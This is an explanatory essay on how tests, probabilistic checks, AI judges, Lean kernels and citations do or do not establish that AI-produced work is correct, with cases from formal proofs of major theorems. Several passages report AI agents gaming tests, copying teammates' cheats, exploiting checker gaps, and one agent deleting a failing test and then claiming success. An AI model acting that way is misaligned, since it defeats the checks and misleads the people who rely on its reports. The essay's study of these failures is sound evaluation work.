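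The share of mistakes a check misses can depend heavily on which AI model made them. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) compared the basic tests for a set of short programming tasks with a more thorough set. The basic tests missed 1.5% of the wrong programs written by Vicuna-7B, a weak early model, and 31% of those written by GPT-4o, probably because a better model's mistakes are harder to spot. Programs that passed were still more likely to be right if they came from a better model, as *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) had also found, because better models wrote fewer wrong programs to begin with. These models are now old, but Iyengar's advice to measure a check again whenever the source of the work changes still makes sense.

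### What repeated attempts do

Suppose a problem is too hard for an AI system, so all its answers are wrong, and the check has a false-accept rate of 1%. If the system makes k independent attempts and stops when one passes, a wrong answer gets through with probability:

1 − (1 − f)^k

If a check accepts 1% of wrong answers, the chance that it accepts at least one of 100 independent wrong attempts is 63%. A reader who sees only the accepted answer and knows the 1% rate could easily think the answer is much safer than it is. With a false-accept rate of one in a million, the chance over 100 attempts falls to about 0.01%.

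If the system can sometimes solve the problem, the share of attempts that pass is a useful clue to whether a passing answer is right. Suppose a system produces 100 answers, most of them wrong, and about one passes by luck. If ten pass, about nine of them are probably right. If two pass, about one is right, and if only one passes, it is probably wrong. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) gives a formula for this effect. It also reports that when human experts re-examined accepted answers to mathematics problems, they found more false ones where the model had needed more attempts. Readers therefore need to know how many attempts the producer made, as well as whether the final answer passed.

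Repeating a check on the same answer can make the check stronger. Twenty rounds of Freivalds' test on one matrix are much less likely to miss an error than a single round, whereas running one round on each of 20 wrong matrices makes it more likely that at least one error will be missed. But repetition helps only if the rounds don't all miss the same errors. Freivalds' test ensures this by choosing a new r each time. *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI* (2026) warns that repeated agreement from an AI judge gives no such assurance.

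Iyengar's study of how eight AI judges rated 11,015 wrong answers to mathematics problems shows why. On average, a judge accepted about half of the answers. If their mistakes had been independent, at least six of the eight judges would have accepted the same wrong answer about 15% of the time, but this happened for a third of the answers. Replacing a single judgement with a majority vote of nine raised the share of wrong answers accepted from 51% to 53%. On hard science questions, though, the same change cut that share by a quarter, so it is worth measuring whether extra judgements help.

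How people combine reviewers' opinions also matters. Suppose five reviewers read a flawed proof, and each has an independent 30% chance of spotting the flaw. A majority will spot it only 16% of the time, but at least one will spot it 83% of the time. *Pessimistic Verification for Open Ended Math Questions* (2025) tested a rule that rejects a proof if any review finds an error. With this rule, AI checking of proofs improved steadily as the number of reviews grew, while majority voting barely helped. The stricter rule works when reviewers seldom object to correct proofs, since a single false alarm is enough to reject a proof.

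### Producers that look for gaps

The formula for repeated attempts assumes that the producer learns nothing from its failures. Suppose a check consists of ten true-or-false questions, all of which must be answered correctly. Someone guessing has about a 1 in 1,000 chance of passing, so with two attempts the chance should be about 2 in 1,000. But if they find out after the first attempt which answers were wrong, they can change those answers and pass on the second without knowing anything about the subject.

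AI training can work in a similar way. Wei argues that the easier a task is to check, the easier it is to train an AI to do it, since training can reward answers that pass. But training rewards a wrong answer that passes as much as a right one, so Stroebl and colleagues warn that models may learn to exploit a check's weaknesses. AI agents do sometimes cheat on tests, and training can push them to do so even if they don't intend to deceive anyone.

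An average false-accept rate gives no protection against this kind of search. Casting out nines catches about eight in nine random errors, but anyone who knows how it works can add 9 to the right answer and pass every time. Freivalds' test is much harder to exploit because its guarantee covers every wrong matrix, so there is no special kind of error to look for. The guarantee depends on keeping the random vector r secret until the producer has committed to an answer. Someone who knew that r would be (1, 0) could put any numbers in the second column of C without being caught.

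Randomness can also repair casting out nines. McConnell and colleagues describe a version that divides by a randomly chosen prime instead of 9 and compares the remainders. Dividing by 7, for example, shows that the clerk's answer of 480 is wrong, because 12 × 34 leaves a remainder of 2 and 480 leaves a remainder of 4.

### Five conditions for relying on a check

The formula for an accepted answer is useful only if its numbers describe the particular claim and producer, and if the check took place. The reader must then decide whether the resulting probability is high enough to act on. This gives five conditions, each with a small example of what happens when it fails.

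1. The check bears on the claim that matters. Suppose a program has to sort the list 3, 1, 2, and the check only looks at whether the output is in order. The program can return 1, 1, 1 and pass. McConnell and colleagues use sorting to make this point, since the check must also confirm that the output contains the same items as the input. *Evolving Local Corrections for Global Constructions in Combinatorics* (2026), which used an AI system to search for mathematical objects, likewise leaves it to mathematicians to make sure that the automatic score reflects the mathematics they care about.

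2. The false-accept rate is low for the base rate. Suppose a laboratory tests 10,000 compounds suggested by an AI, of which ten work. Its test accepts 95% of those that work and only 1% of those that don't, which sounds impressive. But it will accept about 109 compounds, and only nine or ten of them will work.

3. The producer neither controls the check nor had a chance to search for its gaps. Suppose the sorting program can change the stored input. It replaces 3, 1, 2 with 1, 2, returns 1, 2, and passes a check that compares the two lists. McConnell and colleagues suggest that the checker keep a private copy of the input.

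4. Someone performed the check, and others can repeat it. An AI might supply the false matrix C with a note saying that it passed 20 rounds of Freivalds' test. The note is just more text from the same source, like the invented debugging session in the report to curl. Anyone who has A, B and C can run the test instead of believing the note. Repeating a check also guards against luck, since this C would pass a single round with r = (1, 0). *Theorist Toolbox* (2026), about using AI for economic theory, admits to a similar weakness, because it ran some of its simulations from only one random starting point.

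5. The remaining doubt is small for the stakes. If an accepted answer is 98% likely to be right, using it pays on average as long as a wrong answer costs less than about 50 times what a right one is worth. That may be fine for a program that renames holiday photos, but not for one that sets drug doses. Stroebl and colleagues ran this calculation for four models writing short programs. When a wrong program cost four times what a right one was worth, the best policy was to stop after at most five attempts, even if attempts were free. When mistakes cost enough, it was best not to try at all.

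These conditions apply whether a person or an AI did the work, but one may meet them when the other doesn't. A person might make three serious attempts at a problem, while an AI system could make 10,000 overnight. If every attempt is wrong and the check accepts 0.1% of wrong answers, the person has about a 0.3% chance of getting a wrong answer through, and the AI is almost certain to get one through. Someone with no prejudice against AI work can therefore reasonably demand a stronger check for it.

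### Trusting the check itself

A check can also be wrong, and proving that it works requires another procedure that somebody has to trust. *Trusting the Verifier*, from TPTP, a project that collects problems for theorem-proving programs, concludes that only practical experience can end this cycle of doubt.

One program in LEDA solved a problem like pairing up as many workers as possible when only some pairs are willing to work together. Its checker was just 26 lines long, and the people who wrote it thought it was obviously correct. *Trustworthy Graph Algorithms* (Abdulaziz, Mehlhorn and Nipkow, 2019) reports that an attempt to prove this formally revealed that the checker never tested whether the proposed pairs were among the willing ones, so a program could have paired people who refused to work together and still passed.

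This shows that even a very short checker can have serious flaws, but also why it is easier to trust than the program it checks. The pairing program was 280 lines long, and the researchers estimated that proving it correct would take several years. The Max Planck Institute for Informatics' *How to Trust the Output of Your Program* notes that only the checker needs careful examination. People can examine the checker once and benefit every time they use it, whereas checking outputs by hand means starting again with each one.

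People can also test a checker by giving it answers they know are wrong. A few deliberately bad pairings would have exposed the flaw in LEDA's checker. This is harder with a new answer from an AI, because nobody knows yet whether it is right.

Relying on one check concentrates the risk, since a single flaw can affect everything the check has accepted. The one-in-a-million figure for Freivalds' test covers only unlucky choices of r, and a programmer is much more likely than that to make a mistake writing the test. Having different people write separate versions helps, but they may all misunderstand what they are supposed to check. Proof assistants reduce the risk by relying on a small kernel for the final check, though Lean's kernel has had bugs.

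If people have good reason to trust the check, they no longer need to trust whoever supplies the answers. In *The Ouroboros of ZK*, Firsov and Livshits apply this idea to zero-knowledge proofs, which use cryptography to show that a statement is true without revealing why. They argue that if the checking program were proved correct, people could accept such proofs from strangers they don't trust.

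## What a machine-checked proof establishes

An AI system can write millions of lines of Lean by methods nobody understands, but a theorem counts as proved in Lean only if the kernel accepts every step. DeMillo and Lipton objected that the kernel is also software that somebody has to trust, and that the formal statement may differ from what people meant.

### Statement, proof and kernel

A theorem in Lean has a statement, which defines the claim, and a proof, which has to establish it. Lean accepts any statement that follows the rules of its language, including "2 + 2 = 5", but it should never accept a proof of that statement.

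People and AI systems rarely write out every logical step of a proof. They give Lean instructions, its automation expands them into a complete proof, and the kernel checks each step. In *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026), Lean's creator describes the automation as untrusted by design. If the automation makes a mistake, the kernel should reject what it produced.

The kernel's rules come from type theory, which Bertrand Russell introduced in 1903 after finding a paradox in the idea of a set. Most mathematicians work with set theory instead. To reassure them, Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, cites a 1997 paper by B. Werner that shows how to translate each system into the other, given an extra assumption about very large sets.

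Hales also describes how quickly Lean code can now be written. The formal proof of his own theorem, the Kepler conjecture, took about 20 work-years. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that its AI had produced a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. The proof has 13 million lines of Lean. Nobody is going to read that much code, so people need to know which parts they have to read.

### Buzzard's four questions

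Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, answered this in Xena Project's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). He lists four questions to ask before believing that Lean has verified a result, especially if an AI wrote the code:

1. Does the Lean statement match the theorem as people state it in words?
2. Does the code compile, meaning that Lean can process all of it without errors?
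3. Does the code prove that statement?
4. Does the code exploit a bug in Lean's kernel?

To show how a statement can go wrong, Buzzard gives a Lean version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but is false: for all natural numbers a, b, c and n, if n is at least 3, then aⁿ + bⁿ is not equal to cⁿ. It fails because Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean still accepts it as a statement.

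This mistake would do little harm, because nobody could then prove the theorem. A mistake that makes a theorem easier to prove is more dangerous. If someone had accidentally required n to be both at least 3 and at most 2, Lean would accept a trivial proof, since no number meets both conditions.

Anyone who knows Lean can spot Buzzard's error in two lines of code, but some statements are far longer. The Hodge conjecture, an open problem in geometry, currently takes over 10,000 lines to state because Mathlib, Lean's shared library, lacks some of the definitions. The AI company Axiom announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. Its statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. Buzzard has not met anyone who claims to have checked all the definitions of the most unusual groups, called "sporadic". He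 thinks the best evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's code proves it.

The theorem is that every finite simple group is on the list. If a faulty definition had left a group out, the theorem would be false and no proof would compile, so a compiled proof is good evidence against that mistake. It isn't evidence against a definition that put too much on the list, because that would only make the theorem easier to prove.

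Compiling a proof can take more memory than a reviewer's computer has. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, his computer ran out of memory. He told Anthropic he could make no claims about the proof until he had seen it compile, and the company lent him a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

The third question matters because code can compile without proving what it seems to prove. An author can fill a gap with the placeholder "sorry", add a convenient new axiom, or redefine a familiar symbol so that the statement means something else. The Lean community's *Did you prove it?* mentions a simpler failure, in which Lean never compiles the file containing the main theorem.

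The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* tells users to treat unreviewed AI-generated proofs as possibly malicious. It recommends the tool comparator, which takes a trusted copy of the theorem statement and checks that the submitted code proves exactly that statement.

A small audit suggests that the question people are most likely to get wrong is whether a file proves what the text claims. Artificial Wasteland, a website whose pages are the work of an AI model, had 26 Lean files behind its claims of machine-checked results. In the site's own audit, *The Footprint Moved*, AI agents applied Buzzard's questions to all of them. Six kernels accepted every file. Two files no longer compiled under the newest version of Lean but were easy to repair. However, thirteen sentences on the site claimed more than the files proved, and the agents listed twenty lesser discrepancies to deal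 with later. In most of those twenty, the file proved something about its own definition, while the claim on the page was about the thing the definition was meant to represent.

### The Riemann hypothesis

Alpöge released the 17 million lines of his Riemann proof on 20 November 2026, eight days after Buzzard's post. Famous problems attract many wrong proofs, so anyone who saw only the announcement had good reason to doubt it. By the next day, people had answered all four questions, and that reason no longer applied.

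The Riemann hypothesis is that every zero of the zeta function has real part ½, apart from those at −2, −4, −6 and so on. The zeros are closely tied to the distribution of the prime numbers. Mathlib already contained this statement, which takes one line once the zeta function has been defined. The line also excludes the number 1, where the function has no proper value but Lean has to assign one. Buzzard (2021) had mentioned years earlier that proof assistants could express the hypothesis, and promised to eat his hat if a computer proved it unaided within ten years.

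*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) reports that experts in Lean and number theory had carefully vetted Mathlib's statement of the hypothesis. Neither Alpöge nor Claude wrote that statement, so they could not have made it easier to prove, by accident or otherwise.

In *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, Sutherland (2026) logged the tests as they finished on the first day. All 175,187 modules compiled without errors, and the proof used only Lean's three standard axioms. The people who rebuilt the proof on their own machines got the same file of raw proof steps.

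For the third question, volunteers wrote a separate file containing only Mathlib's statement. Comparator and a second, independently written tool confirmed that Alpöge's code proves that statement.

Several kernels then checked the raw proof from an exported file of about 62 gigabytes. The file contains only data, so any malicious code hidden in the original could not interfere. The nanoda kernel took 28 minutes on a large machine, and the con-leche kernel took just over three minutes.

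No kernel rejected any part of the proof. An older version of con-leche did not process it because that version didn't support one kind of definition, but the newer version accepted the whole proof. A kernel called lean4lean hit its time limit on five modules, which passed once Sutherland raised the limit.

The Lean and Mathlib communities certified the statement and proof as correct on 21 November. The Riemann hypothesis is therefore a theorem, and a reader's opinion of AI, Anthropic or Alpöge has almost no bearing on whether to believe it.

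### Who checks the checker

Lean has accepted a proof of something that does not follow from its axioms. On 25 July 2026, Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture that he had produced with AI help. The conjecture is that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add 1 when it is odd, you will always reach 1. Lean's kernel and a copy of nanoda both accepted the "disproof".

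De Moura's postmortem explains how both checkers could fail. Lean's kernel skipped a check on one part of a complicated kind of definition. Nanoda did check that part, but it had an unrelated gap. The disproof's illegal step was in the part that Lean's kernel didn't check, and it was written in a form that nanoda wrongly accepted.

On 28 July Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of a contradiction, from which Lean could have proved anything. The developers posted a fix within an hour of his report. Nanoda's developers had fixed its gap a week earlier, so an up-to-date copy should have rejected the disproof.

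A second kernel gives less protection against a producer that looks for gaps. Kumar thought it was a coincidence that the proof exploited both bugs, though he could not rule out that the AI model had seen the public report about nanoda.

Lawrence Paulson, who created the rival proof assistant Isabelle, thinks the fault lies in Lean's design. In *Why is it all in the kernel?* (Paulson, 2026), he argues that Lean builds too much into its kernel, the part everyone has to trust. Isabelle and similar systems start from a few simple principles and construct complicated definitions from them outside the kernel, where a mistake cannot create a contradiction. This takes much tedious work, but it leaves fewer places for a serious bug.

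Paulson also doubted that independent kernels were worth the trouble. He knew of no case in which one had caught an error that a proof assistant's own kernel had missed, and he suggested that the independent kernel might also fail when it was needed.

His argument for small kernels is convincing, and Lean's developers are now simplifying theirs. His doubts about independent kernels soon looked too strong. Two days after his post, de Moura reported that an OpenAI researcher had used an AI specialised in security to find further mistakes in Lean's kernel, and that nanoda caught all of them. (Paulson readily admitted that Isabelle has had bugs too.)

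In October, *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) announced that Lean would come with con-leche, a kernel that has a proof of its own reliability. Claude wrote both the kernel and the proof, closely supervised by Joachim Breitner, a Lean developer. The proof shows that whatever con-leche accepts holds in a model built from sets, so con-leche can't accept a contradiction unless set theory itself contains one.

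Lean's official kernel checked the proof about con-leche, so a bug in that kernel might have let through a bad proof. But con-leche would accept a false theorem only if it also had a real flaw and the theorem exploited it. People can also check the con-leche proof with other kernels.

A correct design can still fail if the compiler, the software that turns it into a working program, has a bug. Breitner therefore used AI to translate con-leche into Rust, another programming language, and produced a proof that this version, con-ron, follows the same checking procedure. The two versions rely on different compilers, which are unlikely to share a bug.

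Breitner reports in *Riemann con leche* (2026) that 36 checkers for Lean proofs now exist. He has not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean without being asked to. His observation is reassuring but not decisive, since a successful exploit might go unnoticed for a while.

People who believe the Riemann hypothesis on this evidence still assume that set theory is consistent and that many different machines and programs didn't fail in the same way. Nearly all of modern mathematics already depends on the first assumption. The risk of a shared failure is hard to quantify, but it must be far smaller than the risk that a few human referees would miss a mistake in a long proof.

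### What no kernel can compare

A better kernel doesn't help answer Buzzard's first question. The philosopher James Fetzer explained why in 1988, during the long debate that followed De Millo, Lipton and Perlis's paper. A formal proof can relate one formal object to another, but it can't show that a formal object correctly represents something outside the formal system, such as a physical computer.

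Kallel and El Louadi (2026), in *Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity*, apply this to mathematics. Suppose someone wants a program to confirm that a Lean statement matches a question mathematicians have asked in words. The program can only compare formal statements, so someone has to write the question formally first. Someone then has to confirm that this new version matches the question, which is the original problem again. They conclude that the process can only end with unaided human judgement.

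The argument shows that no formal check can settle whether a definition is right, but it doesn't justify the words "unaided" and "human". People can test a definition by proving things that ought to follow from it. For example, someone who doubts a definition of "prime" can use Lean to prove that 2, 3 and 5 are prime and that 1 and 4 aren't. Each test rules out some ways the definition could be wrong, though it doesn't guarantee that the definition is right. An AI can also read a definition and judge it, but its judgment is an opinion, and how much weight it deserves depends on the AI's track record.

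Readers of an ordinary paper, like readers of a Lean proof, have to decide whether its definitions capture the idea they care about. Kallel and El Louadi point out that readers used to do much of this while following the proof, because they couldn't follow it without understanding what it was about. When a kernel checks the proof, someone has to check the statement separately.

Even careful people can get the statement wrong. Kallel and El Louadi cite an example from Hales's work on the Kepler conjecture, a bound saying that packed spheres can fill a share of at most π/√18 + c/r of a ball of radius r. The intended statement has a single constant c for all packings, but the version Hales established allowed a different c for each. The two versions differ only in the order of the phrases "for every packing" and "there is a constant". The error is mild, because for any one packing c/r still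 shrinks to zero as the ball grows and the usual claim about density survives, but no kernel would have detected it.

Kallel and El Louadi also measured how much reading this takes. In August 2026 OpenAI published ten results in mathematics and theoretical computer science, all with Lean proofs. The files containing the statements came to about 56 kilobytes, and the proofs to 20.6 megabytes. To find out what OpenAI had proved, people therefore needed to read only 0.26% of the code.

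But those statements introduced 218 new definitions, and a reader has to compare each one with the standard meaning. A result about colouring networks needed three, while one about the difficulty of a problem used in cryptography needed 40, including its own definition of a computer. In its records, OpenAI described the whole collection as "agent-reviewed", which suggests that no human expert had vetted the definitions.

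By contrast, the Riemann proof, though long, added no definitions to the statement. Authors can't always avoid adding them, because Mathlib doesn't yet cover every field. Where it does, Kallel and El Louadi recommend using its definitions, which other people have already checked, even if that makes the files longer. They also want journals to record who compared the formal statement with the informal one.

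### Unit distances and Connes's conjecture

Kallel and El Louadi use two OpenAI results to show what happens when nobody does this job.

In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Mathematicians expected the answer to grow only slightly faster than n. On 20 May 2026 OpenAI announced that a model had found arrangements with far more pairs. On the same day, five mathematicians, including Noga Alon and the Fields medallist Timothy Gowers, published a shorter version of the proof that they had checked themselves. They traced its main ideas to earlier work, and Gowers said he would recommend the result to one of the leading journals.

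The other result was among the ten from August. Alain Connes had conjectured that the algebras built from two different groups of a certain kind are never the same. OpenAI published a counterexample with a Lean proof. Within a day, a critique claimed that OpenAI's groups failed one of Connes's conditions, which requires every element except the identity to have infinitely many "conjugates", or equivalents under the group's symmetries.

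An OpenAI mathematician rebutted the critique, and other people found an apparent error in it. The critique also looked machine-written, and the institution named on it seemed to exist only as a website. Some participants in the argument asked chatbots who was right. Four weeks later, Kallel and El Louadi still considered the dispute unresolved.

They take no side, but their own account largely settles the critique's main charge. They say the dispute is about whether certain lemmas on conjugates apply to the groups OpenAI built, which is exactly what a kernel checks. They also grant that the Lean statement includes the condition on conjugates and defines it in the standard way. Since two kernels accepted the proof, OpenAI's groups meet that condition.

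The remaining uncertainty concerns the other definitions. The statement is only 223 lines long, but it contains 22 local definitions of specialised ideas. One of them, the definition of "property (T)", covers only spaces up to a certain size. This restriction may well be harmless, but a specialist would have to judge that.

MathWorld, an online mathematics encyclopedia, had accepted the counterexample by 6 August. The dispute doesn't seem to have formally ended since then, and no specialist appears to have published a line-by-line assessment of the definitions. OpenAI has proved the theorem in the Lean file, and this theorem very likely refutes Connes's conjecture.

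Kallel and El Louadi think the two results were received so differently because human experts had worked through only one of them. That is probably part of the explanation, but anyone can understand a question about points one unit apart, while very few people can judge a formal definition of property (T). The counterexample to Connes's conjecture would have taken longer to understand even if experts had been equally willing to study it.

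### The 722 papers

In October OpenAI released far more mathematical manuscripts than specialists could vet. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) counts 722, in 372 families of related results, from about 4,000 problems the company's model had attempted. About half of the manuscripts were unverified at release. Within days, OpenAI withdrew three because of a sign error and revised fourteen.

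It is easy to overstate how much of this Lean has verified, because the available counts differ. According to the Xena Project post, about 45% of the papers, or roughly 325, came with some Lean code. Buzzard also counts only 290 theorems with Lean code, perhaps because related papers can share a theorem. For about 38 of those 290, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. That leaves about 250 for which the code is at least meant to prove the main result.

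One of the 38 is a paper that claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a problem in algebra open since 1960. Its Lean code proves only Corollary 5.4. Buzzard calls this an impressive achievement in itself, and OpenAI had never claimed the code did more. But a reader who saw "with Lean code" beside the title could easily think Lean had confirmed the whole conjecture.

Somebody still has to go through the four questions even for the other 250 or so. In mid-November Buzzard wrote that nobody had yet done this for many of the papers, though he had no reason to expect them to fail.

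The three withdrawn papers had no Lean code, but this is weak evidence in Lean's favour. About 55% of the papers lacked Lean code, so if Lean made no difference and the three were chosen at random, there would be a 17% chance that all three lacked it. The three also seem to have shared one error, in which case the chance is closer to 55%. The better reason to trust the papers with Lean proofs is that a proof with a wrong sign in it will normally fail to compile.

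The papers without Lean need more caution, partly because the model attempted so many problems. If it failed on 3,600 of the 4,000 and OpenAI's own review mistakenly accepted 1% of those failures, the release would contain 36 wrong results, about a tenth of the number of families. Nobody outside OpenAI knows the real rate, but people can at least make this kind of estimate because OpenAI gave the number of attempts, which it hadn't done for its August results.

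### The Navier–Stokes theorem and the written argument

On 8 September OpenAI announced a result about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. One of the seven Millennium Prize problems is to determine whether a smooth flow can "blow up", meaning that some quantity becomes infinite in finite time. According to Quanta Magazine, 10,000 AI agents had worked on the problem, and the Lean check gave mathematicians confidence in the answer. The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* reports that GPT-6 Astra took a further 17 hours to produce the formal version.

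The Lean theorem is proved. People have raised two separate complaints about it, and neither is that the theorem is false.

One complaint is that OpenAI solved a less interesting problem, in which an outside force acts on the fluid. The prize's official wording allows such a force, and OpenAI described its result as resolving the problem, though it did not intend to claim the prize. *Scientific American* called the provision a "controversial loophole" in *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?* (Howlett, 2026). Mathematicians expected the version with a force to be much easier and cared more about the version without one. So a formal statement can match the official wording without addressing what most people wanted to know. Soon after OpenAI's result, in November, Alpöge posted a heavily AI-assisted proof of the version without a force, with about 600,000 lines of Lean.

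The other complaint is that OpenAI's Lean proof differs from the argument in its paper. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, explain how this can happen with a small example. Consider the claim that

x³ − x² − x + 1 ≥ 0 whenever x ≥ −1

The claim is true, because the left side equals (x + 1)(x − 1)², and neither factor is negative in that range. Bastounis and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra a faulty proof that used (x − 1)(x + 1)² instead and asked for a Lean version. The model returned a Lean proof with the right factors. Lean correctly accepted it, but the written proof the model was given was still wrong.

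When an AI system's only goal is a Lean proof that compiles, it has a reason to replace a bad argument, because doing so meets that goal as well as translating a good one would.

Bastounis and colleagues found two mismatches between the Navier–Stokes paper and its Lean code. Lemma 8.6 of the paper estimates the size of a function and its first m derivatives using m + 4 derivatives of another function. The closest result in Lean needs m + 5, so it is weaker. The paper and the Lean code also use different arguments to get different bounds for an effect of the fluid's pressure.

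None of this casts doubt on the theorem. Bastounis and colleagues accept that the Lean code shows it is correct, and they take no position on whether the written proof is right. Other accounts have made this less clear. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* says the dispute is about whether the formal statement captures the informal one. Reed (2026), in a news report on the mismatch in Lemma 8.6, concludes that people must check the Lean version before anyone treats the result as settled. But a Lean proof doesn't have to follow the paper to be valid, and it can use a weaker lemma if that lemma still supports the rest of the proof.

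OpenAI doesn't seem to have replied publicly. It describes its code repository as containing formal versions of "the results presented in" the paper. That is true of the main theorem. Readers could reasonably take the description to cover every numbered lemma too, but it isn't true of Lemma 8.6.

Bastounis and colleagues also prove that no computer program can translate every mathematical text faithfully, because some ambiguities are harder to resolve than any problem a computer can solve. This limit applies to all possible texts taken together and implies little about any particular one. When they asked GPT-6 Astra to look for discrepancies in Lemma 8.6 and in the pressure bound, it found each of them in a little over three minutes. They still had to confirm the findings by hand, which they describe as delicate and very time-consuming.

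The mismatch matters most to mathematicians who want to use part of the paper in their own work. They can rely on the main theorem and on the version of Lemma 8.6 that needs m + 5 derivatives without reading the proofs. If they need the stronger version, they will have to check the paper's argument themselves.

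## What tests, citations and repeated experiments establish

Most of what people ask AI systems for can't be stated as a theorem. Programs, factual reports and data analyses can be checked in other ways, but wrong work passes these checks more easily than an invalid proof passes Lean's.

### Code that passes its tests

A software test runs a program on a chosen input and compares the result with the right answer. Suppose an AI writes a program to identify leap years, and someone tests it on 2000, 2023 and 2024. A program that just stores the three expected answers would pass. So would a program that treats every year divisible by 4 as a leap year, but it would be wrong about 2100, because century years are leap years only when they are divisible by 400.

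Most programs have too many possible inputs to test them all, so tests only sample how a program behaves. They also miss any requirement nobody wrote a test for. For example, the person who asked for the program may want colleagues to be able to read the code, or want the rest of their software left unchanged.

METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) measured how much tests miss. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, used SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real problems from open-source projects. A model succeeds on a problem if its patch, or proposed code change, passes the tests. METR asked four maintainers from three of the projects whether they would merge, or accept into the project, 296 patches by five AI models, 265 of which had passed the tests. METR didn't tell the maintainers whether a person or an AI had written each patch.

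Maintainers can be fussy or inconsistent, so METR also had them review 47 human-written patches that the projects had already merged. The maintainers accepted only 68% of these. METR therefore treated 68% as a full score, which means a model with 34% of its patches accepted would score 50%.

Even after this adjustment, the models scored about 24 percentage points lower on maintainer review than on the tests. Maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the patches that passed the tests. Some of the rejected patches fixed the problem but were badly written, while others broke something else or didn't fix the problem at all.

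Failing the tests was better evidence that a patch was invalid than passing them was that it was valid. Maintainers also looked at 31 failed patches, covering 27 problems, and found that the tests had rejected a valid patch for only one problem.

This study doesn't show that people write better patches than AI, because the human patches had already been through review, while each model got one attempt and no feedback. METR thinks better instructions could solve many of the quality problems. The newest model in the study, Claude Sonnet 4.5, is more than a year old, so the gap may be quite different for current models.

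In February 2026, OpenAI argued that SWE-bench Verified no longer measured progress by the most advanced models (Baker, 2026, *Passing tests are not enough*). It cited flaws in the tests and contamination, which happens when a model has seen the problems or their solutions during training. A model that remembers a solution can pass the tests without being able to solve a similar new problem.

A test is stronger when the people who will use the code decide what counts as success. AI Beat (2026) describes FrontierCode, a benchmark that the AI coding company Cognition released in June. For each task, a maintainer of the project wrote a grading guide that covers six aspects of a patch, including whether it behaves correctly and whether it breaks anything that used to work. This comes much closer to testing what a project needs, but building the tasks took more than 20 maintainers over 40 hours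 each.

### When the producer aims at the test

A passed test is weaker evidence if the producer was trying to pass it by any means available. AI agents sometimes do this, some far more than others.

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security startup launched in December 2026, measures how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks. For each of 20 models, it averages the share of runs with cheating across 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, at 0.8%, and Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% of runs. The highest rates were 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash, according to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

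Gray Swan designed the scenarios, so these rates don't show how often the models cheat in everyday use. But differences this large affect how much a passing result can be trusted. Suppose cheating always gets an agent past the tests, while honest attempts pass 60% of the time. Then about one pass in 75 is a cheat if the agent cheats in 0.8% of runs, and about three in four are if it cheats in 62.8% of runs.

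So even when code is checked with a test, it still matters which model wrote it. Knowing only that an AI wrote it is less useful, because even two of Google's models differ here by more than 50 percentage points.

Instructions also affect whether agents cheat. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026), 33% of agents cheated in the first round when told that work passing the visible tests would be accepted. Agents that saw a teammate's cheat usually copied it, even when it was labelled as rejected. A manager who runs many agents on a shared project therefore can't treat their results as independent evidence.

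Hidden tests, which the producer can't see before finishing the work, make cheating harder. Suppose someone tests the leap-year programs on 100 years picked at random from a 400-year stretch of the calendar. The program that stored three answers will almost certainly fail, since about a quarter of the years are leap years and it identifies hardly any of them. But the divisible-by-4 program is wrong in only three of the 400 years, so the random tests will catch it only a little over half the time. Someone who knows how the calendar works would test 2100 and catch it at once. Hidden tests therefore work best when their author knows where mistakes are likely.

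Tests have to stay hidden. If an agent can resubmit its work until it passes, it gradually learns what the tests contain. Gray Swan keeps its test items private so they don't end up in training data.

It also helps if someone other than the program's author writes the tests. If a model writes both the program and the tests, and treats every fourth year as a leap year, the tests will count 2100 as a leap year and the program will pass because both contain the same mistake. An independent author could make that mistake too, but is less likely to if they work from the official rule instead of the program.

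Finally, someone other than the agent should run the tests. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) studied 8,600 real sessions with coding agents and found that agents severely misrepresented their success in about 2% of them. In one session, an agent that had to update a set of tests deleted one it couldn't get to work, then reported that it had updated them all. At that rate, a team with 50 sessions a week should expect about one severe misrepresentation a week. Running the tests again usually takes a single command, and comparing the list of tests before and after the session would reveal the deletion.

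### References that exist and references that support the claim

A citation makes a factual claim easier to check, but someone still has to look up the cited work and find out whether it exists, whether it supports the claim, and whether it is reliable.

In January 2026 GPTZero, which sells AI-detection software, reported that it had scanned 4,841 papers accepted by NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and confirmed 100 invented references in 51 of them. Those 51 papers, about 1% of the total, had all passed peer review. GPTZero has a commercial interest in finding such cases, but anyone can look up a reference to check that it exists.

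Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher, keeps a database of court cases in which someone submitted material invented by AI, often citations to judgments that don't exist. It listed just over 500 cases by early November 2025, and he was adding a few more each day. The database includes only cases that somebody caught, and nobody knows how many other filings contain fake citations.

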